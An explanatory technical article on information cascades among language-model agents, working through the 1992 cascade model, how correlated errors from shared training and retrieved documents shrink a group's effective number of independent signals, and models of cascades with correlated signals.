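# Information cascades among AI agents that share their reasoning and their training data

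## The standard cascade model and its two assumptions

In an information cascade, an agent's best action is the same whatever its private evidence. A cascade can arise when agents decide one after another and each sees what the earlier ones chose. Once the earlier choices favor one option strongly enough, a sensible agent copies them, and later agents can't learn what its own evidence was. A long line of careful agents can therefore settle on a wrong answer that their combined evidence would have ruled out. Economists published the theory in 1992 to explain fads and herding among people. The theory is now relevant to agents built on large language models because developers increasingly connect them so that one model's output becomes another's input.

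Unlike the people in the original model, language-model agents can pass on written reasoning along with an answer, and they learned from overlapping data. Whether shared reasoning prevents cascades or leads a group to count the same evidence several times depends on how each difference changes the model.

### The binary model

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) begins with nearly the simplest example that produces a cascade. An unknown state is either H or L, with equal probability. Agents act once each, in a fixed order known to all, and each wants its action (H or L) to match the state. Before acting, each agent receives a private signal, h or l, which points to the true state with probability q, called the signal's precision (0.7 in the examples below). The signals are conditionally independent,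 meaning that given the state, one agent's signal carries no information about another's. Each agent sees every earlier action but none of the earlier signals.

The bookkeeping is easiest in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of H divided by the probability of L. Even odds are zero on this scale, and positive numbers favour H. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, becomes an addition:

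new log-odds = old log-odds + log [ P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | L) ]

At q = 0.7, an h signal adds log(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, and an l signal subtracts the same amount, so one h and one l cancel.

The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows that signal, and every later agent can infer the signal from the action. Suppose the first agent chose H. The second agent then starts at 0.85. If its own signal is h, it reaches 1.69 and chooses H. If its signal is l, it ends at exactly zero and is indifferent, so the model needs a rule for ties. Assume for now that a tied agent follows its own signal. The second action then also reveals the second agent's signal.

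After two H actions, the third agent's log-odds of H are 1.69 before it uses its own signal. An l signal lowers them to 0.85, which is still a 70% chance of H, and an h signal raises them, so the agent chooses H either way and a cascade begins. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third one's action, so it faces the same decision, as does every agent after it. The public belief, which is the probability of H for an observer who has seen everything shared so far and has no signal of its own, stays at 0.845 however long the line grows.

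If the first two agents had chosen different actions, those actions would have cancelled out, and the third agent would have been in the same position as the first. Whether a cascade starts therefore depends only on how many more agents have chosen one action than the other, and a lead of two is enough to start one.

### How often the cascade is wrong

The probability of a correct cascade follows from taking the agents in pairs. Suppose q = 0.7 and earlier choices are evenly split. The next two agents both receive correct signals with probability q², or 0.49, and both receive misleading ones with probability (1−q)², or 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases their signals differ and the process restarts. The cascade is therefore correct with probability q²/(q²+(1−q)²), or about 0.845. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the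 thirty years of work since the original papers, gives this formula for agents who follow their own signal when tied.

In the 1992 paper, tied agents toss a fair coin instead. A second agent who chooses H after an H may therefore have had an l signal and chosen H by coin toss. Its action has probability 0.85 if the state is H and 0.65 if the state is L, so it adds only log(0.85/0.65), about 0.27, instead of 0.85. The third agent starts with log-odds of 1.12. An l signal lowers them to 0.27, a 57% chance of H, so it still chooses H. The cascade begins on weaker evidence, and its chance of being correct is q(q+1)/(2(1−q+q²)), about 0.753.

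Changing the tie-breaking rule raises the error rate from about 15% to about 25%. Cascade figures are therefore comparable only if they use the same rule, so later sections specify which one they use.

Neither figure is a large improvement on the 70% that an agent achieves alone. In a May 2021 draft of the survey, which keeps the coin toss, Bikhchandani and colleagues measure the gain from watching others as a share of the gap between an agent's accuracy alone and 100%. The share stays below one half at every precision. At q = 0.7 it works out to about 18%, or 48% if tied agents follow their own signals.

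Cascades also start quickly. At q = 0.7, if agents follow their own signals when the evidence is tied, an average of about three and a half agents act before a cascade begins, and the chance that ten agents act without a cascade is 1.3%. If they break ties by tossing a coin, the average is about two and a half.

Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached the same conclusion, and his opening example is starker. A hundred people choose in turn between restaurants A and B, with prior odds of 51 to 49 for A. Ninety-nine of them have signals that favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first. The second person infers a signal for A from that choice. It cancels her own signal for B, leaving only the prior, which favours A by 0.04 in log-odds. She chooses A, as she would have with either signal, and all the others follow her. A single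 action sets off the cascade here because the prior breaks every tie in the same direction.

In Banerjee's formal model, the options form a continuous line with one correct point, some agents have no signal, and a false signal is pure noise. Agents still see earlier choices but not the information behind them, and they still herd. He calls the cause a "herd externality" because an agent who joins the crowd benefits herself but deprives later agents of her evidence.

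### What the group would know if it could see the signals

In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues compare agents who see only earlier actions with agents who see all earlier signals. They find that behaviour is identical in the two cases until a cascade would have begun, and then differs. When signals are visible, an agent who acts against its own signal still adds it to the common pool, so a long enough run of contrary evidence reverses the group's choice.

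If the signals are independent, the majority of the pool becomes more accurate as the pool grows, as the law of large numbers implies. At q = 0.7 the majority of three signals is right 78% of the time, the majority of eleven 92%, and the majority of twenty-one 97%. Seven visible signals are enough to beat the better of the two cascade figures, which adding agents cannot improve. In Banerjee's example the third diner would see two signals for B and one for A, and would go to B.

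Order also stops mattering when agents can see each other's signals. If only actions are visible, the signals h, h, l, l put everyone in an H cascade, while l, l, h, h put everyone in an L cascade. If the signals are visible, the fifth agent is correctly left at zero in both cases because the signals cancel out. This visible-signals case is the benchmark for judging any scheme that shares more than actions.

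### Cascades, herds and very strong signals

People often use "herd" and "cascade" interchangeably, but the difference matters when the data are a log of agents' actions. In a herd, all agents from some point on take the same action. In a cascade, an agent would take the same action whatever its own signal was. A herd can form without a cascade if some signals are strong enough to overturn any history but no agent in the run happens to receive a contrary one that strong. A cascade also doesn't always mean that evidence is lost. When all signals are visible, the pool soon outweighs any single binary signal, so a late agent is in a cascade, but its signal still joins the pool, and enough contrary signals will reverse the group. A thousand identical answers in a log are therefore compatible with perfect pooling and with almost none. Changing one agent's private evidence may not distinguish the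 two, since its action can stay the same in both cases. Changing the evidence of a long run of agents would, because a group that pools its signals would reverse, while a group in an actions-only cascade would not.

Whether wrong cascades last depends on how strong private signals can be. Signals are bounded if there is a limit to how far any one of them can move an agent's log-odds. The binary signal is bounded, since at q = 0.7 it never moves the log-odds by more than 0.85. Signals are unbounded if arbitrarily strong ones, in either direction, occur with positive probability. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that with two states and two actions, agents eventually learn the truth if and only if signals are unbounded. However lopsided the history, some agent will eventually receive a signal strong enough to make it act against its predecessors,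 and its action is highly informative because only strong evidence could have caused it.

Bounded signals with a continuous range of strengths can produce a limit cascade, an intermediate outcome in which the public belief approaches a limit short of certainty but never reaches it. Every agent could in principle still be swayed, but from some point on none is, and the action they settle on may be wrong.

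It is doubtful how much unbounded signals help in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out in the survey that no data could distinguish a source that very rarely yields overwhelming evidence from one that never does, and that learning from actions can be extremely slow even when it eventually succeeds. An agent that can run a decisive check, such as executing the disputed code, may have something close to an unbounded signal, but one that can only consult its memory probably does not.

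### The two assumptions

The derivation makes many simplifying assumptions, including a known precision and agents who all reason correctly about one another. The argument here depends mainly on two of these assumptions.

One assumption is that agents see only the actions of earlier agents. If they also saw the evidence behind those actions, the third agent's evidence would not be lost to later agents. In 1992 Bikhchandani and colleagues called this the least informative of the cases they could have studied, and defended it partly by arguing that actions may be more credible than words. That concern still applies to AI agents, whose written reasoning may not be credible. Agents could also share something more informative than an action but less informative than their full signal, such as a stated probability.

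Some systems of language models fit the actions-only assumption. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of agents choose among 48 newly generated songs, presented as titles and lyrics. The agents exchanged no messages, but in the "influence" conditions they saw how many recommendations each song had received from earlier agents. Across eight parallel runs with the same model and songs, different songs became the most popular. For all 13 models, when the display also ranked songs by their counts, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to isolated agents did. Models that scored higher on a general capability index diverged less from their isolated judgments, so the strongest systems may be less prone to this effect.

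This is good evidence of herding but weaker evidence of cascades in the strict sense. Song recommendations have no correct answer, so the model's state and q are undefined. The design also does not vary one agent's private evidence to see whether its choice changes.

The other assumption is that agents' signals are conditionally independent given the state. The derivation uses this assumption whenever it adds one agent's log-odds to another's. If two signals share a cause other than the state, the sum is too large.

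A test of whether agents' signals are independent has to hold the truth fixed, because accurate agents will often agree simply by tracking the same truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind correlate at 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions, with overlapping training data as one candidate explanation. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for all three models, so this measure does not hold the truth fixed. Two agents with independent signals of precision 0.7 who honestly forecast 70% or 30% would have errors that correlate at 0.84, with no shared cause beyond the outcome itself. The published correlations therefore do not establish an effect of shared training, though they may well reflect one.

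Agreement on wrong answers is stronger evidence against independence, because independent mistakes should scatter when a question has several wrong options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that models agree substantially even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more. Conditional independence therefore looks false for language models in general, but how far they depart from it is still an open question.

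### What a signal is for a language model

The theory takes each agent's signal as given. A language model's view of a question, before it observes other agents, comes from its weights (the numbers fixed in training), the prompt, any documents it has retrieved, and the random sampling of its words.

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, explicitly map the cascade model onto language models. They divide a model's input into a system prompt with the instructions, a context that can include earlier agents' actions, and a user prompt that they treat as the private observation. The language model turns this input into a probability distribution over outputs, and a separate Bayesian component then updates a belief and picks an action. They prove that a sequence of such agents ends in a cascade, even when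 the agents share a finite number of private observations. The proof covers agents with the Bayesian component, so it does not by itself show that off-the-shelf chatbots cascade.

In this scheme, the weights are part of the function that turns inputs into outputs, not of the inputs themselves. Copies of one model share that function, so whatever the weights contribute to one copy's judgment, right or wrong, they also contribute to every other copy's.

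Experimenters can make the prompt private. *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) gives a language model the textbook set-up almost word for word. In its medical task, the model reads one symptom that favours appendicitis or sigmoid diverticulitis with 66.7% accuracy, together with the diagnoses of one to three colleagues who are each right 66.7% of the time. Although the prompt states the symptom's accuracy, the model also draws on whatever its training taught it about vomiting and appendicitis, and another copy would draw on the same knowledge. In deployed systems the prompt is often less private, because agents on one task tend to receive the same brief and may well retrieve the same pages if they query the same search tool.

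Sampling randomness is private to each agent unless agents share it. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had single models answer whole sets of questions many times and looked for groups of questions that came out right or wrong together on the same passes. He detected no such groups in the twelve runs where each answer had its own random seed, but he did in all three runs where the questions in a pass shared a seed or a set of worked examples. His test compares different questions within a pass, whereas agents in a group face the same question, but the mechanism should carry over because shared random numbers or examples make outputs correlated.

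Private randomness is a poor substitute for private evidence, though. If a model's weights and prompt give it a 90% chance of answering a question wrongly, a hundred copies with separate seeds will produce about ninety wrong answers. More samples give a better estimate of how the model tends to answer, but they add no evidence about which answer is correct.

### Four cases

Each of the two assumptions can be kept or relaxed, which gives four cases. A rationale here is the written reasoning an agent shares with its answer, and it is faithful if it reports the evidence and steps that actually produced the answer.

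| | Agents share only actions | Agents share reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent signals** | The 1992 model: a cascade is almost certain, and at q = 0.7 it is wrong about 15% or 25% of the time, depending on the tie rule | Close to the visible-signals benchmark, provided that rationales are faithful and complete |
| **Correlated signals** | Each action carries less new evidence than the 1992 model assumes | Agents see more of one another's evidence, and may count a common source several times |

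Agents that run on the same model and read each other's explanations belong in the bottom right cell, where both of the 1992 assumptions fail.

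## How much independent evidence similar models hold

A group that sees every signal gets closer to the truth as it grows, but only if the signals are independent. If agents tend to make the same errors, ten of them hold less evidence than ten independent agents would, and a short calculation shows how much less.

### What correlated signals are worth

Suppose that n agents each estimate the same quantity. Each estimate has an error that averages zero and has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation c. The variance of the summed errors then has n terms of σ² and n(n−1) covariance terms of cσ². Averaging divides the total by n², so the error of the group's average has variance

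σ² [1 + (n−1)c] / n

The average of m independent estimates has an error with variance σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n / [1 + (n−1)c]

This m is the effective number of independent signals. Ten agents whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. As n grows, m approaches 1/c, so at a correlation of 0.5 a group of any size provides no more evidence than two independent agents.

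| Error correlation c | 3 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |

If the errors are normally distributed, an average contributes log-odds in inverse proportion to its variance, so the effective number also measures evidence on the log-odds scale. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

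The formula assumes that all errors have the same variance and that the group takes a plain average. If the correlations differ between pairs, their mean can stand in for c, but a plain average may then be a poor way to combine the estimates. For example, if nine of ten estimates are identical copies and the tenth is independent and equally good, the mean correlation is 0.8 and the plain average is worth 1.2 independent estimates. A group that knew about the copies would count them once and have two independent estimates. Because the formula describes the variance of an average, it is only a rough guide to how often a majority vote is right.

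### Why a group that pools everything can stay wrong

Each error can be split into a shared part, with variance cσ², and a private part, with variance (1−c)σ². Averaging n estimates divides the variance of the private part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged. As n grows, the group's average therefore approaches the truth plus the shared error.

The same thing happens to a jury. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that jurors' votes are independent given the evidence presented in court, but not given the defendant's guilt or innocence. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability that its majority is right converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

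A vote on a yes-or-no question needs its own formula. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, give each agent a hidden score with a common random term and a private one, and the agent errs if its score crosses a threshold. If each agent is right with probability q and the scores correlate at r, the majority of an infinitely large group is wrong with probability

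Φ( −Φ⁻¹(q) / √r )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At q = 0.7 and r = 0.5 this comes to 23%. (A score correlation of 0.5 is weaker than it sounds: mark each answer right or wrong, and the marks correlate at only about 0.32.) The infinite group is thus right 77% of the time, slightly less often than the majority of three independent signals. Even the actions-only cascade does better if its signals are independent, at 84.5%. Li and Hai also prove that if the correlation is positive in both states, no rule that uses only the votes can bring the error to zero.

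Real answers show the same split. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, put 529 numerical estimation questions to 15 open-weight models and collected 2.5 million answers before any agent saw another's. They measured errors in powers of ten. On any one question, a model's repeated answers scattered independently around their own centre, which was usually offset from the correct answer. For the median model, question-to-question variation in this offset accounted for 91% of the error variance. Teams of thirty therefore had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single agent's. With errors of the same sizes but independent random signs, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%.

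How much evidence agents share also matters if they decide at different times. *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions* (Stickler, Ott and colleagues, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which partly shared evidence makes the earliest deciders less accurate than later ones, although average accuracy does not change.

### Separating shared error from shared accuracy

Raw agreement between two models is a poor measure of c because it rises with accuracy even when the models' mistakes are independent. For example, suppose two models answer four-option questions, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. They agree on 52% of questions if each is right 70% of the time, and on 81% if each is right 90% of the time.

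When two models both get a question wrong, they can't be agreeing because they both found the right answer. In the four-option example, models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree one time in three. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models agree when both are wrong, using two public leaderboards. One, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, has answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, most with ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random choice among the wrong options. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, which has 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. The rate was higher than random for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and for 97.5%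 of pairs on HELM.

Accuracy also has a sizeable effect. In the paper's regression for HELM, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company adds only two points on HELM but nearly seven on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

Counting how often two models give the same wrong answer doesn't work on yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers always match. Researchers can instead mark each answer right or wrong and correlate the marks. This avoids the flaw in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, where different models' forecast errors on a question are all calculated from the same outcome. For example, two independent signals that are each right with probability 0.7 have uncorrelated marks.

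Correlating judges' scores directly understates how much independent evidence they hold, because competent judges all give good work high scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) finds mean correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the scores of 13 model judges and infers that no panel is worth more than about 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. Some of that correlation comes from shared accuracy, so the true limit may well be higher.

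### How correlated current models are

Several 2026 studies report how strongly models' errors correlate, mostly for models that developers use to judge other models' outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the one chosen by the majority of 100 human annotators. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. They compared a panel of three 2026 frontier models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) with ten judges, made by giving five small open-weight models two prompts each.

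| Source | Models | Error correlation | Agents | Effective number | Limit (1/c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different open-weight models | 0.59 | 30 | 1.65 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Nine models, seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Small open-weight judges | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
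| Hossain and colleagues | Three frontier models | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The figures come from different tasks, so their range matters more than the ranking of the rows. Different models provide more independent evidence than copies of one model, but overlapping errors limit every group in the table to the evidence of fewer than five independent agents.

The evidence is firmest for copies of the same model. Li and Hai measured 28 models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. They held the truth fixed by estimating correlations separately for cases where the right answer was yes and cases where it was no. Repeated samples from one model had hidden scores with a median correlation of 1.00. The average between open-weight models of different families was about 0.6. Prompting copies differently may not help much. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tried to make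 errors less correlated by assigning different reasoning strategies to repeated attempts at competition mathematics, and reports that the approach failed.

It is less clear whether using models from different companies helps, and a model's company seems a weak guide to whether it adds evidence. Using different companies helps a little on the leaderboards, but Fortuna and Bertalanič could not distinguish pairs within a family from other pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that errors correlated about as strongly between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

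Such models gain little accuracy by voting. Kohli calculates that nine independent judges with the panel's individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The actual panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8%. Methods that weight the judges by accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. Human annotators were less alike than the models, with effective numbers of 4.0 to 5.8 on Kohli's three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the panel.

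In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4%, but the majority vote did not always select that answer.

A panel with a higher effective number of independent judges is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues added five open-weight judges to six frontier ones and got an effective number of 3.8. The majority vote of the eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-model frontier panel. Weak judges make many mistakes of their own, which lowers the correlation between judges' errors without removing the errors they share.

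Agreement between models can still be useful evidence when their errors are highly correlated, because those errors may be rare. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that four models from different families were unanimous and wrong on only 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and on none of 530 mathematics problems. The paper counts four of those six as genuine shared errors. The effective number describes how much further opinions add to the first one, which may already be very accurate.

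### How much of the correlation could be an artefact

Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so when two models independently answer a question with three wrong options incorrectly, they will choose the same wrong option more than one time in three. If one option attracts 70% of mistakes and the other two attract 15% each, the models will match more than half the time.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for how often wrong answers to each question coincide. For every pair among 38 models, they estimate this rate from the other 36. The excess agreement that remained averaged 0.167 across ten benchmarks for the pairs whose free-form writing shared the most patterns and 0.086 for those that shared the fewest, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum.

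This correction removes too much for pooling evidence, because the baseline subtracts the shared error from wrong options that every model tends to choose. It also doesn't fully remove the effect of question difficulty. The baseline uses each model's overall error rate, so two models that fail on the same hard questions still score as more similar than chance. The result shows that some pairs are more alike than models in general, but it can't give the total correlation that the formula requires.

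Models also tend to favor or avoid certain answer letters. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and its smaller version chose option D too rarely even when the options were shuffled. To compare GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, Ding therefore estimated the agreement expected by chance using each model's own distribution of wrong letters. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both erred, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, compared with an expected 27% to 38%. Each pair had only 12 to 15 shared failures, and the excess was not statistically significant for the strongest Claude model.

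Ding also found that agreement among a model's repeated samples had only a weak positive correlation with accuracy. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples on a science question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

Ali looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what each model's overall skill would predict. The largest such pattern followed the letter of the correct option. When he moved the options to new letters, the pattern stayed with the letter rather than the question. It also depended heavily on one small model that answered "A" in 81% of its replies. He then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right with the options in all four positions. This left only a marginal excess over what skill would predict, which he traced mainly to two pairs of near-duplicate models.

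This weakens the inference from correlated errors to a shared gap in knowledge, particularly for multiple-choice tests with a fixed option order. It does less to weaken the claim that errors are correlated. Ali's baseline allows some questions to be harder than others for every model, and failures on the same hard questions are part of what limits a group. His data record only whether each answer was right, so they can't show whether two models chose the same wrong answer. The test also often misses moderate effects. In simulations, it detected a second skill half as strong as the main one only about a fifth of the time.

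Correlations also appear on questions without lettered answers, such as the estimation questions Fortuna and Bertalanič used. Their models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, which cautious but independent estimators would also do. With that trend removed, the average errors of different models on each question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69.

Mistakes in the answer key are a bigger worry for the frontier figures. When the key is wrong on a question, every model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose three judges make independent mistakes, each appears to be right 92% of the time, and 5% of the labels are wrong. Their marks would correlate at about 0.56, the correlation Hossain and colleagues measured for frontier judges with the same apparent accuracy.

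They tested label noise in their open-weight bank and found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation. But those judges are wrong on over a third of items, so a few bad labels make little difference. Label errors could still be part of the reason correlation rises with accuracy on the leaderboards, because a larger share of a better model's apparent errors are really errors in the answer key.

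Wrong labels are unlikely to explain all of the models' common error. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible label errors, and removing those questions changed the common error by only about 5%. It is therefore safe to treat copies of one model as close to a single source. For different models, c is clearly above zero, but its size depends on the task and the quality of the answer key. The value of 0.56 for frontier models is best treated as possible but not settled.

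### Shared training and shared documents

Overlapping training data could explain any of these correlations, but so could ambiguous questions or unstated conventions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built for grading. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, but its data can't be used to distinguish between them.

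Agents in deployed systems can also share errors through the documents they retrieve, in addition to those they share from training. Suppose that training accounts for 30% of the variance of an agent's error, the retrieved documents for another 30%, and random sampling for the rest. Copies of one model that read the same documents then have an error correlation of c = 0.6, and however many there are, they can't provide more evidence than 1.7 independent agents. If they read different documents whose errors are unrelated, c falls to 0.3 and the limit rises to 3.3. Changing the documents further can't raise the limit, because the remaining correlation comes from training.

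Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, isolates the effect of shared documents. Agents traded cryptocurrencies in simulations based on past minute-by-minute prices. They all saw the same market data, followed the same conservative risk limits, and could not communicate. Song varied only the fraction of retrieved documents that the agents had in common. As this fraction rose from 0 to 1, the average correlation between two agents' actions rose from 0.04 to 0.41, and the agents' combined positions became more volatile.

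The agents could not have copied one another, so their trades would have shown herding even though there was no cascade. When they had no documents in common, their actions were almost uncorrelated despite the identical price data, which suggests that anything else they shared had little effect in this task.

The 0.41 correlation can't be used in the formula for the effective number because it is between the agents' actions, not their errors. Agents that read the same accurate report should trade alike. But Song found that average profits did not systematically improve with overlap, which counts against the explanation that the agents traded alike because they were better informed.

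Overlap in documents is easier to find and change than overlap in training. An operator can check which pages each agent retrieved and give different agents different pages, but copies of one model all have the same training. The drawback of splitting up the documents is that if a single page contains the answer, the agents that don't receive it are more likely to be wrong.

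## Cascades when signals are correlated and only actions are seen

Correlated signals reduce the evidence that a group holds. When agents see only one another's actions, correlation also changes how much of that evidence reaches later agents. An agent who knows that its predecessors may have used the same source should give less weight to their agreement. Agents therefore rely on their own signals for longer, and later agents can infer something about those signals from their actions. This can delay a cascade, and a later cascade is based on more evidence. Whether the delay makes up for the evidence lost to correlation depends on how the signals come to be correlated.

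Economists have done very little work on cascades in which signals are correlated and agents see only actions. Even the general model in the survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, which allows signals with any number of values, assumes that signals are independent given the state. *Herding with Multiple States* (Chen, 2026) lists the features that earlier work covers and cites only one paper on correlation across signals, *Social Learning with Correlated Information* (Awaya and Krishna, 2026). In that paper's model, each agent's signal may repeat the previous agent's. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) studies a different pattern, in which some agents consult one common AI signal and the rest have their own signals.

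Both models generously assume that agents know how the signals are correlated and reason correctly about it. Agents who overlook the correlation would count copies of the same evidence as new evidence, and even careful agents may not know how good their common source is. Huang (2024) adds uncertainty about the quality of the common source to the sequential model.

### Signals that can repeat the previous agent's

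Awaya and Krishna keep the two states, two signals and two actions of the 1992 model. The first agent's signal is right with probability q. Each later agent's signal copies the previous agent's with probability p, and otherwise is a fresh draw, also right with probability q. p can be interpreted as the probability that neighbours in the line share a source. Each agent alone is as accurate as in the 1992 model, so any change in the group's accuracy comes from the correlation.

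The log-odds bookkeeping needs one change. If an agent's signal differs from its predecessor's, it must come from a fresh draw, so it counts in full (0.85 at q = 0.7). If the two signals match, the second may be a copy, so it counts for less. How much less depends on what Awaya and Krishna call the persistence parameter:

γ = P(a wrong signal repeats) / P(a right signal repeats)

A repeated signal adds log(1/γ) to the log-odds, where γ is the probability that a wrong signal repeats divided by the probability that a right one does. If signals are independent and q = 0.7, γ is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and a repeat adds 0.85, as much as the first signal. If p is one third, a wrong signal repeats with probability 0.53 and a right one with probability 0.80, so γ is 0.67 and a repeat adds only 0.41. As p approaches one, γ does too, and a repeat adds almost nothing.

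A herd still forms with certainty. A repeated h cancels a repeated l, and a switch in one direction cancels a switch back, so the public belief moves among a finite set of values until a herd starts. From each of these values, a long enough run of matching signals starts a herd, and such a run eventually occurs. The members of the herd ignore their own signals, so the herd is also a cascade.

These herds don't become easier to break as they get longer. An agent with a contrary signal can infer that a fresh draw occurred sometime after the last informative action, so its signal has the same weight after a thousand copied actions as after one.

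### Why the error rises and then drops

In Awaya and Krishna's example, the prior probability of H is 0.6 and q is 0.7. The prior adds 0.41 to the log-odds of H and breaks ties, so the example's error rates are not comparable with the 15% and 25% for an even prior.

If the first agent chooses H, a herd on H starts at once, however correlated the signals are. A later agent's contrary signal only cancels the first agent's signal, which leaves the prior favoring H, as in Banerjee's restaurant example. Wrong herds start this way 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3).

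Correlation matters if the first agent chooses L. Suppose the second agent also chooses L and the third has an h signal. That signal cancels the first L, which leaves the prior of 0.41 minus the weight of the second L. With independent signals, the second L weighs 0.85, so the total is −0.44 and the third agent joins a herd on L. If p is slightly above one third, the second L weighs slightly less than 0.41, so the total is positive and the third agent follows its own signal. A herd on L then needs three L actions instead of two.

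After an opening L, a herd on H requires two H actions if p is below 0.296, and three if p is just above that.

The table gives the probability of a wrong herd on either side of the first four thresholds, calculated from Awaya and Krishna's general formula. (The thresholds come from their definitions, because the expression they print for the L threshold gives values of γ above one, which are impossible.)

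| Repeat probability p | Persistence γ | What changes | Wrong herd just below | Wrong herd just above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.429 | Independent signals | – | 22.0% |
| 0.296 | 0.643 | H herd after an opening L needs three H actions, not two | 25.5% | 24.7% |
| 0.333 | 0.667 | L herd needs three L actions, not two | 25.2% | 22.3% |
| 0.569 | 0.802 | H herd after an opening L needs four H actions | 25.5% | 25.1% |
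| 0.597 | 0.816 | L herd needs four L actions | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 1 | 1 | All signals identical | 25.8% | 30.0% |

Between thresholds, the error rises smoothly because a herd still starts after the same number of matching actions, but each action carries less evidence. At a threshold, a herd needs one more matching action to start. An agent who would have copied the others now follows its own signal, later agents learn from its choice, and the error drops.

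This happens infinitely many times as p approaches one. The drops shrink, but so slowly that they add up to an infinite total.

The last row shows that even rare fresh draws help. If each signal repeats the previous one 99% of the time, an opening run must reach 102 L actions before it becomes a herd. A run that long includes about one fresh draw, which gives a group with a wrong first signal some chance to recover. If all the signals are identical, a longer run adds no information, and the group is exactly as accurate as its first member.

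### When some correlation is better than none

No level of correlation does better than independence in this example, but Awaya and Krishna prove that some correlation helps if q is close enough to the prior. If the prior is 0.65, q is still 0.7 and signals are independent, a third agent who has seen L, L is only just willing to ignore an h, since its log-odds are −0.23. A repeat probability p of one seventh is enough to remove that margin. The chance of a wrong herd then drops from 22.7% to 19.5%, which is below the 20.7% for independent signals, and it stays below 20.7% until p reaches about 0.23.

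The gain is therefore little more than one percentage point, over a narrow range, and it depends on agents knowing p well enough to tell which side of a threshold they are on. The result is best treated as a reason not to assume that more correlation always means more wrong herds.

Correlation also affects what an analyst can infer from a log of actions. When correlation rises just past a threshold, actions become less alike even though signals become more alike, because agents follow their own signals for longer. Awaya and Krishna also show that any finite sequence of actions that begins with L can result from correct reasoning if the correlation is high enough. Choosing H after ten L actions would be a mistake if the signals were independent, but it may be right if they are persistent. An analyst who doesn't know the correlation can't tell from the actions alone whether the agent gave its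 predecessors too little weight.

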